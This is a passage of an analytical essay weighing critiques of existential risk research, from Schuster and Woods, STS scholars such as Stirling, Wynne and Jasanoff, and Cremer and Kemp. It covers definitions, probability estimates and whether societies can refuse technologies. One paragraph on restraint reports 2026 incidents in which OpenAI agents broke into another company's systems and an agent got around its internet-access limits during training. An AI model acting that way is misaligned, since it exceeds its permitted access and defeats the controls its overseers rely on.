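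Bostrom's definition doesn't depend on who survives. If a disaster killed eight billion people, but 10,000 settlers on another planet survived, prospered and had descendants for a billion years, humanity would have kept its potential, so the disaster would not be existential. Bostrom would still count the deaths as a terrible loss. But an account of safety under which this outcome could count as a success for humanity needs a further principle about who gets a place among the survivors, which the definition doesn't include. Joe Davidson discusses this kind of escape in "Extinctiopolitics" (*New Formations*, 2023), which links existential risk studies with billionaires' plans to leave the Earth.

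Claire Colebrook, a critical theorist discussed at length in Schuster and Woods's *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* (2021), suspects that the field already has such a principle. Because Bostrom wants to preserve "Earth-originating intelligent life", she argues that he would save intelligence, and that the loss of a people with less of it would count as "merely" genocide. She connects this with a long history in which people who thought themselves more intelligent took the land and lives of others.

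Bostrom's calculation does not support Colebrook's criticism, because it values two similar lives equally and gives no extra value to intelligence. "Dysgenic pressures", one of his crunches, gives her more support. There he considered whether less intelligent people might have so many more children that advanced society could not continue. He thought this process was too slow to matter, but he had still treated the fertility of some living people as a possible threat to humanity, which is close to what Colebrook fears. Schuster and Woods agree with much of her criticism but do not reject calculation as she does. They think people should be able to use it to assess existential risks while still criticising the reliance of such assessments on statistical models.

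### Whether the critique fits the later field

Schuster and Woods say the field ignores how unevenly disasters affect people. They cite Molly Wallace, who argues in *Risk Criticism* that companies move dangerous work to countries with weaker rules, and Rob Nixon, who calls the gradual poisoning of poor people's surroundings "slow violence". Lists of existential risks rarely include harms such as a drained river or a polluted well. Schuster and Woods also say the field offers no substantial critique of capitalism, although an economy that must always grow may itself endanger everyone.

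Bould (2023) began his *American Literary History* review, *Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, Calamity theory*, in the same spirit. He first listed disasters already in progress, among them rising temperatures, exhausted soil, dying species and military budgets far larger than climate spending.

Much of this critique is fair to Bostrom's 2002 paper, but it was already out of date as a description of the whole field in 2021. Third-wave researchers had by then begun to ask who is exposed to a hazard and why they are vulnerable. Schuster and Woods acknowledge part of this change, writing that most scholars in the field prefer to speak of global catastrophic risks and do not insist on total extinction.

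They reply that the old definition remains prominent, citing Ord's *The Precipice*, then a year old, and a definition Torres wrote before turning against longtermism. Torres had defined an existential risk as one that permanently stops people from turning much of the universe's usable energy into "astronomical amounts" of what they value. So the criticism of the definition still applied to current work. The criticism of lists, borrowed poetry and missing references applies mainly to one author, and mostly to one early paper.

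### Probability as a licence to speculate

The second chapter, "Probability and Speculation", is about what Schuster and Woods call the "rhetoric of probability". They argue that writers on existential risk seldom calculate anything and use the language of probability as a spur to imagine utopias and dystopias. Their example, from the first chapter, is Bostrom's ranking of bangs from most to least probable. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity may be living, badly designed superintelligence, and engineered disease. Natural pandemics, asteroid impacts and runaway global warming were at the bottom.

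Bostrom gave no probabilities for these risks, so a reader cannot tell whether nanotechnology is twice as likely as nuclear war to end humanity or a hundred times as likely, or what evidence would change the order. Ord's 2020 table lists AI first and has no separate row for nanotechnology or the simulation. Bostrom and Ord's different judgements can explain the change, but nobody could have derived either order from a record of past cases.

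Schuster and Woods find it curious, after the coronavirus, that Bostrom ranked pandemics so low. This is a weak example, because he was ranking causes by their chance of ending humanity, and COVID-19 came nowhere near doing so. Schuster and Woods themselves note that he would have called it only a catastrophe.

The charge also needs adjusting for Bostrom's 2013 paper and for Ord, because both give numbers. Bostrom's multiplication is explicit, but he supposes a reduction in risk of one in a hundred million and does not show that any project could achieve it. The calculation gives the value of such a reduction, but a charity cannot use it to find out whether its work reduces the risk by that much, by a thousandth of that or by nothing. Someone who uses the huge total to recommend a particular project, without evidence of how much that project reduces the risk, is doing what Schuster and Woods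 describe.

This is why they care about the difference between the unlikely and the impossible, which they say the field has hardly examined. An impossible scenario adds nothing to an expected value, however many lives are at stake, but Bostrom's arithmetic can make a very unlikely one worth millions of lives. A writer who moves a story from "impossible" to "very unlikely" therefore makes it an urgent problem, perhaps without new evidence. Evidence can sometimes settle whether a scenario is possible, as it did for the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but it is hard to see what could settle the fear that we live in a simulation that could be switched off.

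Schuster and Woods apply the distinction to Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the whole Earth into paper clips because its makers told it to produce as many as possible. They suspect that this may be impossible, and ask who would program such a machine. But Bostrom uses the paper clips only to illustrate his concern that a very capable machine might pursue any badly chosen goal to the exclusion of everything else, and his critics recognise that this could happen by accident.

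They have a better objection to Bostrom's claim that people may get only one chance with a new technology. They say the claim assumes that an AI or a doomsday weapon appears suddenly and fully formed. If dangerous AI develops in stages, people may be able to learn from smaller failures, as they do from ordinary epidemics. They may not be able to if it develops suddenly, or if the early failures look different from the fatal one. Whether people can learn in time therefore depends on the speed and course of development, and a close reading of Bostrom cannot establish either.

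The chapter also describes Ord and others as thinking in the future perfect ("will have been"), imagining a distant future and judging the present by whether it will have led there. *CPH3.1.4 Futurecide* (2025), an essay in critical posthumanism, calls a similar move "reverse teleology". People start from a technological, posthuman future and reason backwards to conclude that the present was always going to produce it. Other futures, including ones with less growth and more care for the environment, then no longer seem possible.

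Ord does not think a good future is guaranteed, so only a weaker form of the criticism applies to his work. He judges the present by a future he hopes for, and people who hope for a different one would count different things as failures.

### What existentialists mean by "existential"

Schuster and Woods write that they have never seen anyone in the field discuss the word "existential". Researchers use it to mean that the existence of humanity is at stake. In philosophy the word is associated with existentialism, a tradition that includes Søren Kierkegaard, Martin Heidegger and Simone de Beauvoir. Existentialists start from the situation of a particular person who has a body, must choose how to live and will die. They hold that no outside description, however complete, can replace that person's own experience.

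The chapter takes its main idea from Heidegger, who argued that people are involved with a world and with other people from the start, rather than beginning as detached minds that later take an interest in things. He called this involvement "care". Schuster and Woods know that relying on him is awkward, because he supported fascism and was an antisemite, and because the human being in his philosophy has no race, sex or parents. They therefore also draw on Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, who wrote about how it feels to live as a woman or as a Black person in a society that treats some bodies as inferior.

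They draw on these thinkers to argue against transhumanism. In their view, people care for themselves and one another because they are fragile and their time is limited. Bostrom hopes that technology will remove much of this fragility. They argue that this would also remove the conditions in which care makes sense, so his way of saving humanity would end what makes a life human. They call this an attempt to "de-existentialize" people, and find it ironic that he founded an institute for the future of humanity.

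A reviewer for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective found the existentialist critique "fruitful" but described the shared word "existential" as a "coincidence of word choice". The reviewer is right about the word. Researchers can study extinction without discussing existentialism, just as economists can write about depressions without discussing psychiatry, so the omission is not in itself an error.

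The argument about fragility does not depend on the word, but it proves less than Schuster and Woods want. They quote the philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas, who said that a being without anxiety would have to be infinite, but Bostrom's posthumans would be finite. A person who lived for a thousand years could still lose a friend, fail at something important or die in an accident, and would have reason to care about all three. The objection applies to an invulnerable mind, but hardly at all to someone with a longer life or a better memory.

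Many transhumanists also have existentialist concerns. Sandberg informally polled them and found that many had come to transhumanism in search of a meaningful life. Schuster and Woods think these people confuse meaning with the fulfilment of wishes. But the poll suggests that at least some transhumanists have thought about what makes a life worth living and reached a different answer.

### Whether humanity has a duty to seek utopia

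In an essay drafted in 2007, Bostrom described four possible futures for humanity: extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau and posthumanity. Schuster and Woods are astonished that staying on the plateau, merely remaining human, could count as a failure. They recall the story that Picasso saw the cave paintings at Lascaux and said, "We have invented nothing." They argue that art thousands of years old does not rank below modern art, and that people on a technological plateau could go on creating and changing.

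Bostrom counts a plateau as a catastrophe only if it is permanent, so a society that puts off human enhancement for a thousand years has lost little by his standard. In his *Letter from Utopia* (2010), from which the book's conclusion takes its title, a possible future self tells a present-day human how good posthuman life is so "that you may choose it for yourself". The letter is an invitation, but if all of humanity read it, thought it over and declined for good, the result would still be a drastic loss of potential by Bostrom's definition. Because humanity cannot permanently decline the invitation without causing what Bostrom counts as a catastrophe, the invitation is close to a duty, and the criticism holds on this point.

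A person can also support transhumanism without sharing the concern with preventing extinction. A writer for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) found Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom treats risk as a threat.

Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger's, shows that an existentialist can want to prevent extinction without wanting utopia. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that technology had given people the power to destroy the conditions of their own lives, which earlier moral philosophers had taken as fixed. He thought that only human beings can be responsible for anything, and that they therefore have a duty to make sure beings capable of responsibility continue to exist. He expressed this duty as a command not to endanger "the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He saw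 no duty to make future people perfect or immortal, or to give them astronomical benefits.

Jonas thus supports the field's main practical aim without appealing to total future happiness or transhumanism. Schuster and Woods rightly treat his book as a critique of transhumanism, but it equally shows that concern about extinction need not come from Silicon Valley or total utilitarianism.

The philosopher Ray Brassier attacks the existentialists from the left. He questions whether it is reasonable to accept birth, suffering and death as facts that nobody may change. People already depend on tools, machines and the microbes in their bodies, so he sees no natural human condition to protect. He would use technology to remake people for the sake of a more equal society. Schuster and Woods agree that nature is not sacred, but they answer that such a change might be irreversible, and that people should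 not use their power to revise themselves in a way that destroys that power.

Bostrom's argument from uncertainty about morality rests on similar reasoning. He fears that a permanent ban on enhancement would close off future options, while his critics fear that enhancement itself would. A later generation could lift a ban more easily than it could undo a superintelligence that humans no longer controlled. This is a reason for caution about the technology, which Bostrom also recommends, but not for ruling it out permanently.

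Brassier also argues that humanity will die out whatever it does, because the sun will fail and eventually the universe will run down. Schuster and Woods say that researchers of existential risk ignore this fact or choose a nearer time horizon without saying so. They are wrong about Bostrom, whose 2013 definition covers only "premature" extinction and whose calculation uses a finite number of years.

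They are right that the choice of time horizon has large effects. They suggest that political thinkers should work with a period such as 100,000 years, a figure taken from Madsen's film *Into Eternity*, and admit that it is arbitrary. With a billion people alive at a time, that period would contain 10¹² lives of 100 years each. Bostrom's reduction of one in a hundred million in existential risk would then save 10,000 lives in expectation instead of 100 million, and stopping the genocide of a million people would save a hundred times as many.

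## The critique from science and technology studies

Schuster and Woods object to how writers on existential risk use probability. Scholars of science and technology studies (STS) complain more broadly that governments and their advisers treat almost every gap in knowledge as a probability that only needs calculating. These scholars developed their critique mostly from cases such as chemicals, nuclear accidents and genetically modified crops. Few of them have written about extinction, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to it.

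### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, such as an insurer's chance of paying for a house fire. Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, extended Knight's distinction in *Keep it complex* (2010). He distinguished four conditions, based on what people know about the possible outcomes and about the likelihood of each. Stirling wrote about subjects such as energy and crops, but existential risks fit the same scheme.

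| Condition | Likelihoods | Outcomes | An existential risk that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | known | known | The impact of a very large asteroid |
| Uncertainty | not known | known | A nuclear war that ends civilisation |
| Ambiguity | known | disputed | A society that gives up human enhancement for good |
| Ignorance | not known | not fully known | A danger from a technology nobody has thought of yet |

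Only the asteroid suits ordinary risk assessment, because astronomers can count craters and track the objects that might hit the Earth. They can use this evidence to estimate the chance of an impact, but not whether survivors would rebuild. Nobody has a comparable record of nuclear wars. People might agree on how likely humanity is to give up enhancement and still disagree about whether that would be a catastrophe, as Bostrom holds, or a reasonable choice.

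*AI under great uncertainty* argues that governments make AI policy under great uncertainty, and researchers do disagree about how likely a disaster is. Governments also face what Stirling calls ambiguity, because people disagree about which futures with AI would be bad, and ignorance, because AI may have effects that nobody has listed.

Stirling recommends different methods for different conditions. Under uncertainty, advisers can work out an optimistic and a pessimistic case separately and state the assumptions behind each. Under ambiguity, they can show how the ranking of options depends on the question asked, since "what is safest?" and "is this worse than what we have now?" may have different answers. Under ignorance, they can ask how easily people could reverse a decision that turned out badly, and keep several technologies going in case one fails. He still thinks probabilities work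 well for road accidents, airline safety and familiar diseases.

### Knowledge that holds only under certain conditions

In *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne distinguished risk, uncertainty and ignorance, and added a fourth category, "indeterminacy". Wynne (2019) explains in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* that indeterminacy arises partly because complex systems escape people's control, and also because scientists learn something under limited conditions, forget those conditions, and apply the knowledge far beyond them.

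Wynne's research on sheep farming in Cumbria, in north-west England, shows how a forecast can fail because of a wrong assumption rather than a miscalculation. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills, and government scientists expected restrictions on selling the sheep to last about three weeks. They had relied on studies of clay soils, which lock caesium away, and assumed that the hill soil would behave the same way. But the hill soil was acid and peaty, so the grass kept taking up caesium, and some restrictions lasted until 2012.

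Researchers have used the length of human history to produce one of the field's firmest figures, that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 14,000 a year. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that this similarly assumes people are as vulnerable now as they were in the Old Stone Age. Hunter-gatherers did not depend on power stations or imported grain, but they lacked vaccines and large food stores, so the risk today could be higher or lower than the record suggests.

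Wynne's main example of ignorance is CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Regulators approved them in the 1960s without knowing that they would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985. In Wynne's account, NASA had missed it in its satellite data because its programmers had assumed that such large losses must be errors. The ignorance was less complete than he suggests, because the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. After that, people knew of the danger but not how fast or where the damage would appear.

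Wynne also describes a public meeting in London in 2001. A member of a government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee that assessed genetically modified crops whether people might reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns". The chair asked which ones, and later said that scientists could not act on "imaginings from some fevered brow".

Existential risk researchers would probably have agreed with the questioner. Bostrom included a category for dangers nobody has thought of, and Ord gave unforeseen human-made risks a probability of one in 30. An STS scholar can welcome Bostrom's category and still ask what evidence could support Ord's number. Wynne suggests looking instead for conditions that make surprises more likely, such as companies rushing to turn immature research into products.

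### What a single probability hides

Stirling reviewed 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of the studies gave very narrow margins of error or none at all, but results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* argues that this gives interested parties a strong incentive to choose whichever assumptions produce the number they want.

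Figures for existential risk also depend on which futures people count as catastrophes. Suppose three people agree on the facts. For the coming century, they all give a 5% chance to extinction, 10% to a permanent technological plateau, 20% to a world in which posthumans have replaced *Homo sapiens*, and 65% to everything else. The first counts only extinction and puts the risk at 5%. The second uses Bostrom's definition, which adds the plateau, and gets 15%. The third is content with the plateau but regards replacement as the end of humanity, and gets 25%. They disagree only about what is worth preserving, though a newspaper that printed the three figures would seem to be reporting a scientific dispute.

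Real estimates cause similar confusion. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly present Ord's total of one in six as the chance of extinction, although it also includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia.

This argument opposes relying on a single total, and researchers can answer it without giving up probabilities. If the three people published a figure for each future, readers could apply their own values. Researchers could also say more about where each figure came from. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz devised a notation for this, called NUSAP after its five entries. Funtowicz (2021) explains it in a short guide. Ord's estimate for AI could be written in NUSAP as follows.

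| Entry | What it records | Ord's estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The figure | 1 in 10 |
| Unit | What the figure measures | Existential catastrophes in the next hundred years |
| Spread | The margin of error | Perhaps three times too high or too low |
| Assessment | A judgement about the figure | Allows for the efforts he expects people to make |
| Pedigree | How somebody produced it | One philosopher's judgement, which draws on a survey of machine-learning researchers |

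The pedigree of an asteroid estimate would include evidence from craters and telescopes. Ord's table puts that estimate, which rests on counting, in the same column as one that rests mostly on judgement. He discusses the evidence elsewhere in the book, but a reader who sees only the table cannot tell that the two estimates differ in this way.

Groups of experts can also show their disagreements. Stirling cites as a model the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates and publishes its members' differing recommendations with their reasons. When he and his colleagues took a similar approach to crop policy, mapping how leading advisers' rankings of the options depended on their assumptions, civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use". But the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, was pleased to have the alternatives set out.

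### Who checks the science

Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) argued in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* that questions need a different kind of science, which they called "post-normal", when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". The name contrasts with "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for routine puzzle-solving within an accepted theory.

Funtowicz and Ravetz placed problems on two scales, uncertainty and how much is at stake in the decision. When both are low, researchers can apply standard methods. At middling levels, the problem calls for professional judgement, like that of a doctor or an engineer. When either is high, they want an "extended peer community", in which everyone with a stake in the decision helps to check the evidence. They see this as an addition to ordinary science, which remains necessary.

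They were particularly worried about computer models of risk. A model's inputs may be guesses collected from experts, and its makers may only be able to compare the results with other untestable models. Anyone who estimates extinction risk from a survey of experts faces the same problem.

Existential risks qualify as post-normal easily, perhaps too easily, because high stakes alone are enough. Even asteroid impacts count, although astronomers understand them fairly well, so the category groups asteroids with AI, whereas Stirling's table separates them.

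The case for extending peer review also depends on the danger. Cumbrian farmers knew things about their hills that the scientists did not. Nurses know how a clinic copes in an epidemic, and people who have lived through long power cuts know how a town feeds itself without electricity. But nobody has practical experience of a superintelligence, so on that subject ordinary citizens can contribute more to the debate about which risks are acceptable than to the technical evidence.

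Sheila Jasanoff, an STS scholar at Harvard, proposed a wider change in how governments assess technology. In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), she called risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and similar methods "technologies of hubris". She argued that experts who use them tend to concentrate on what they already know. They also shut out people who cannot put their objections in technical terms, and seldom revise their starting assumptions. Toxicologists, for example, kept refining their tests while assuming that people are exposed to one chemical at a time.

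Jasanoff's "technologies of humility" are methods for examining what prediction leaves out. They cover framing (what a project is for), vulnerability (who may be hurt), distribution (who benefits) and learning (how anyone can know). Suppose a government wants to make a virus more dangerous in a laboratory to prepare a vaccine. A risk assessor would estimate the chance of a leak. Jasanoff would also have people ask whether the vaccine could be developed in another way, who near the laboratory lacks good medical care, which countries would get the vaccine, and whether outsiders could see the accident records.

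Jasanoff called these ideas untested and warned that public participation can harden a dispute. Learning is the hardest of the four to apply to extinction, but people could learn more from near misses and smaller accidents if laboratories had to report them publicly.

### Visions that direct money and effort

Jasanoff also studies how ideas of the future shape the present. In 2007 the US National Science Foundation funded her to compare "sociotechnical imaginaries" in different countries. These are visions of a desirable future, reached through science and technology, that a society shares and builds into its institutions. In a 2009 paper, she and Sang-Hyun Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials saw their role mainly as containing a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials saw nuclear power as a means of national development.

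Such a vision has effects whether or not it comes true, because people invest, choose careers and write laws in expectation of it. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach applied this idea to the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable, disruptive and something their country had to adopt, though they hoped it would lead to different societies. A government that announces that AI is coming and funds it accordingly helps to make its own forecast true.

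The field's hopes for a posthuman future may work in a similar way, though so far they belong to a movement more than to a whole society. Cremer and Kemp compare them with the "Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1995 name for Silicon Valley's mixture of free-market economics and technological determinism. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann makes the related objection that ethicists who debate imagined technologies neglect present ones.

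Funding has followed the field's concerns, but this does not show that the vision guides how donors spend. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, had by December 2021 granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential, and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics. A critic can argue that AI received more because it is central to the future the donors hope for. Donors who cared only about reducing risk might also have divided the money in much the same way, since Ord put the risk from AI at three times the risk from engineered pandemics. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how the foundation made its decisions.

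### Whether societies can refuse a technology

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's founding texts often assume technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a largely fixed path that politics can do little to change. One of their examples is Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that, unless technological development ceases, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that technology can provide.

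Someone can accept the conjecture and still support a ban on a dangerous technology. Bostrom sets no date, so the conjecture is compatible with a ban that delays the technology for 200 years, which might be long enough to find a defence.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has described a process he calls "military-economic adaptationism", which could produce a similar result. Societies can refuse a powerful weapon or machine, but they then tend to lose wars or markets to societies that adopt it. After enough competition, the technologies that give the greatest advantage are in use almost everywhere. Cremer and Kemp consider this more sophisticated than simple determinism, but they say it has the same practical effect, which is that researchers seldom consider stopping a technology.

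Most STS scholars reject determinism because they have found that developments others considered inevitable involved choices. Stirling gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which was never inevitable but became standard by crowding out its rivals. Cremer and Kemp add that early industrial water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Factory owners adopted steam anyway because they could put the engines in cities, where many people were desperate for work.

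These examples show that societies choose between designs, but Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities. Factory owners could get mechanical power from either water or steam, and typists could have typed on other keyboards. A better counterexample would be a capability that people wanted and could have developed, but did without for a long time.

Ord thinks technology can be controlled. Mitcham (2021), in *Engineering Existential Risks*, quotes him as saying that a permanent freeze on technology would probably be an existential catastrophe, but that humanity might sensibly press "more lightly on the accelerator". Cremer and Kemp reply that, although Ord considered AI the largest risk, he recommended research to make it safe instead of measures to delay or stop it. Bostrom and Ord favour developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that this is easier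 than a ban. They also say that the field is often more willing to stop dangerous biological research than AI research, and suspect that this is because AI is central to the future the field's founders want. Another possible reason is that AI could bring much larger profits and military advantages, which would make a ban harder to maintain.

Mitcham, a philosopher of technology, thinks Ord overlooks the people who make technology, hardly mentioning engineering even though engineers can decline to build something. He cites the philosopher Michael Davis, who argued that engineers should not plan much further ahead than they can expect suitable engineers to be around, which is about two or three generations. Davis concluded that engineers should refuse to work on a nuclear waste store like the one planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. This would make restraint a professional duty, but it works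 only if employers cannot easily find engineers who disagree with that duty.

### Cases of restraint

During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to prolong the monsoon to disrupt its enemy's supply routes. The ENMOD convention of 1976 banned the hostile use of techniques that modify the environment, and Cremer and Kemp write that the ban seems to have curtailed research on these techniques. But making rain had not given the United States a decisive advantage, so governments gave up little by agreeing to the ban. The convention also allows peaceful uses, and several countries still seed clouds to produce rain.

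CFCs were much more useful, and governments agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Mitcham notes that chemical engineers invented CFCs and then a replacement, but it took international politics to get countries to adopt the replacement. People kept their refrigerators, so this was another choice between designs.

Campaigners can sometimes stop a product before it reaches the market. In 1998 an American seed company patented a method of making crops produce sterile seed, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. After rumours that Monsanto would buy the company, a small activist organisation named the method the "Terminator" and campaigned against it worldwide. Monsanto backed down. In Jasanoff's reading, the public assessed the technology because official procedures had failed to do so. The public did refuse a technology in this case, but the method was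 still years from sale, and Monsanto had customers to lose.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has partly failed. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme. The Soviet Union broke the ban for about two decades, but it did not gain a decisive advantage or cause the ban to collapse. The United States, which had renounced such weapons in 1969, did not rebuild its arsenal.

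OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that it then paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). It set no date for resuming, saying only that it first had to be confident in additional safeguards.

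These pauses show that a company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. They are weak evidence that it could stop for years, because the August pauses were short and the companies meant to continue once they had better safeguards. In February, Anthropic had also weakened its commitment to pausing. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

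### When one defector is enough

Defenders of the field can answer that, as Bostrom argued in 2002, a ban may fail even if almost everyone keeps it. He thought an imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, since a little cheating does only a little damage, but that a single breach could be fatal with machines that copy themselves in the wild. If ten governments each have a 95% chance of keeping a ban for a decade, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 40%.

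None of the cases of restraint refutes this argument. Cheating on CFCs could not have ended humanity, and the Soviet programme shows that a government can hide a forbidden project for years. But a ban still has some value, because a secret programme is usually slower than an open one, and delay gives other people time to prepare. The defector's motive also matters. A government has a strong reason to race for a weapon it can control, but much less reason to race for an AI that it expects to escape its control and kill its own citizens too. Restraint therefore depends partly on whether rivals agree about the danger.

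How well a ban can be enforced depends partly on how easily inspectors can find a forbidden project. Bostrom's doubts about bans applied mainly to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. Developers currently train the largest AI models in enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a small laboratory working on a virus. If they learned to train equally dangerous models on ordinary computers, a ban on AI would become much harder to enforce.

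## The critique from inside the field

Most scholars of science and technology studies look at existential risk research from outside, but Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* while working at the field's two leading institutes, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They call the study of global catastrophe vital and credit the field's founding approach with drawing attention to extinction. But they argue that this approach's methods are not good enough for the subject, and that policies based on them could make a catastrophe more likely.

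### Three pillars

Cremer and Kemp call the combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism the "techno-utopian approach". In their account, its proponents believe that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of well-being, much of it in posthuman lives, and that losing the chance of that future would be an existential catastrophe. They conclude that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent the loss, if necessary by exceptional measures.

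Suppose people live sustainably and fairly on Earth for the next billion years but make no major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year, because humanity never reaches technological maturity in either case. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this strange.

Bostrom can answer that two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad, but his rule of thumb, maxipok, does not distinguish among existential catastrophes. His larger calculation hardly distinguishes among them either. A billion people living peacefully on Earth for a billion years amounts to 10¹⁶ lives, compared with 10⁵² if humanity settles the reachable universe, so the first future would achieve only one part in 10³⁶ of what was possible.

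Few authors hold every part of the approach. Cremer and Kemp call it an "ideal type", a simplified model that real cases match only roughly, and compare it to the idea of capitalism, which is useful even though capitalist countries differ. To show the approach's influence, they counted citations in May 2021. Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 between them, while a 2018 paper proposing an alternative had 24. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. Bostrom's papers had been out much longer, but each had still collected roughly 40 citations a year, against about 8 for the alternative. Some of those citations will have come from critics.

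Critics who argue against an ideal type can also attribute to an author beliefs he does not hold. Ord offers reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on utilitarianism, such as obligations between generations. Cremer and Kemp reply that these are reasons to care about extinction but not to accept strong longtermism. They are right, though Ord does not need strong longtermism to justify trying to prevent a catastrophe that he thinks has a one-in-six chance of occurring within a century.

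### Values inside the definitions

Cremer and Kemp examine Bostrom's and Ord's definitions as well as one by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". All of these definitions measure a catastrophe by the future it destroys rather than by its effects on the people who live through it.

Bostrom at least names his standard, technological maturity, so a reader can reject it. Ord leaves "potential" open, which seems more neutral, but Cremer and Kemp argue that this only makes his values harder to see. In the last chapter of *The Precipice*, he describes humanity's potential largely in terms of settling space and transforming human beings. He also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, and they take such a collapse to mean a permanent return to life without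 farming. They object that he never explains why farming, cities or states bring humanity closer to its potential. Someone who cares most about freedom or equality might not regret losing them.

The definitions are also vague. Suppose a nuclear war leaves a 10% chance that civilisation never recovers, and otherwise has no lasting effect. The war then destroys about 10% of the expected value of the future. A researcher who thinks 5% is a "large fraction" will call it an existential catastrophe, and a colleague who sets the threshold at 50% will not, although they agree on every fact. Researchers could solve this problem by choosing a cut-off, but that would not settle a disagreement about what makes the future valuable.

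Cremer and Kemp therefore propose to divide the field into four subjects:

- **Extinction ethics:** whether and why human extinction would be bad.
- **Existential ethics:** which forms of society, now and in the future, are good or bad.
- **Catastrophic risks:** what causes global catastrophes and how likely they are.
- **Extinction risks:** what contributes to the chance of human extinction, including global catastrophes.

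An epidemiologist could then estimate the chance that a virus kills everyone without having a view on posthumans. Philosophers who disagree about extinction could all use the estimate. One of them, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born.

This division works well for a virus, but less well for slower changes. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the existing species, *Homo sapiens*, because they can observe it and ask its members what they want. Suppose that over a thousand years parents freely choose small genetic changes for their children, until nobody alive belongs to *Homo sapiens*. The species is then extinct, although nobody has been killed. A researcher has to decide whether to count this alongside the virus before calculating the risk of extinction,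 and that decision is an ethical one. Cremer and Kemp's proposal partly allows for this, since they ask for the division only "where possible" and accept that risk analysis always involves some values.

### The Long Reflection

To deal with disagreement about the future, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level, a condition he calls "existential security". People would then begin a "Long Reflection", a patient, collective discussion of what humanity's potential is. In the meantime, as Cremer and Kemp understand him, potential means the entire set of possible futures.

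They object to the order of these steps. Their argument is as follows:

1. To reach existential security, people must find and reduce the existential risks.
2. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's potential, so people cannot find these risks until they know what the potential is.
3. People will find out what the potential is only in the Long Reflection, which comes after existential security.

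On this argument, people need the results of the Long Reflection before they can start it.

Ord might answer, as Cremer and Kemp suggest, that people can recognise some threats without agreeing on what they hope for. Almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good futures. Likewise, a doctor can save an unconscious patient's life without knowing her plans. This is a good answer for extinction, and Cremer and Kemp largely accept it there, so the second step of their argument is too strong as a general claim.

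For other dangers, Ord would have to say that humanity should keep as many futures open as it can. This advice is clear when one policy leaves open everything that another does and more, but it doesn't help when each policy closes off something different. A permanent ban on genetic enhancement would rule out a posthuman future, while allowing enhancement might rule out a future in which all people still belong to one species. Anyone choosing between them has to decide which loss is worse, which is the question Ord wants to leave for the Long Reflection.

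Cremer and Kemp add that nobody wants to keep every future open. Ord himself wants to prevent permanent dystopias, so he needs to know what makes a society dystopian. They point out that people's values already clashed over how to respond to COVID-19, a much smaller crisis.

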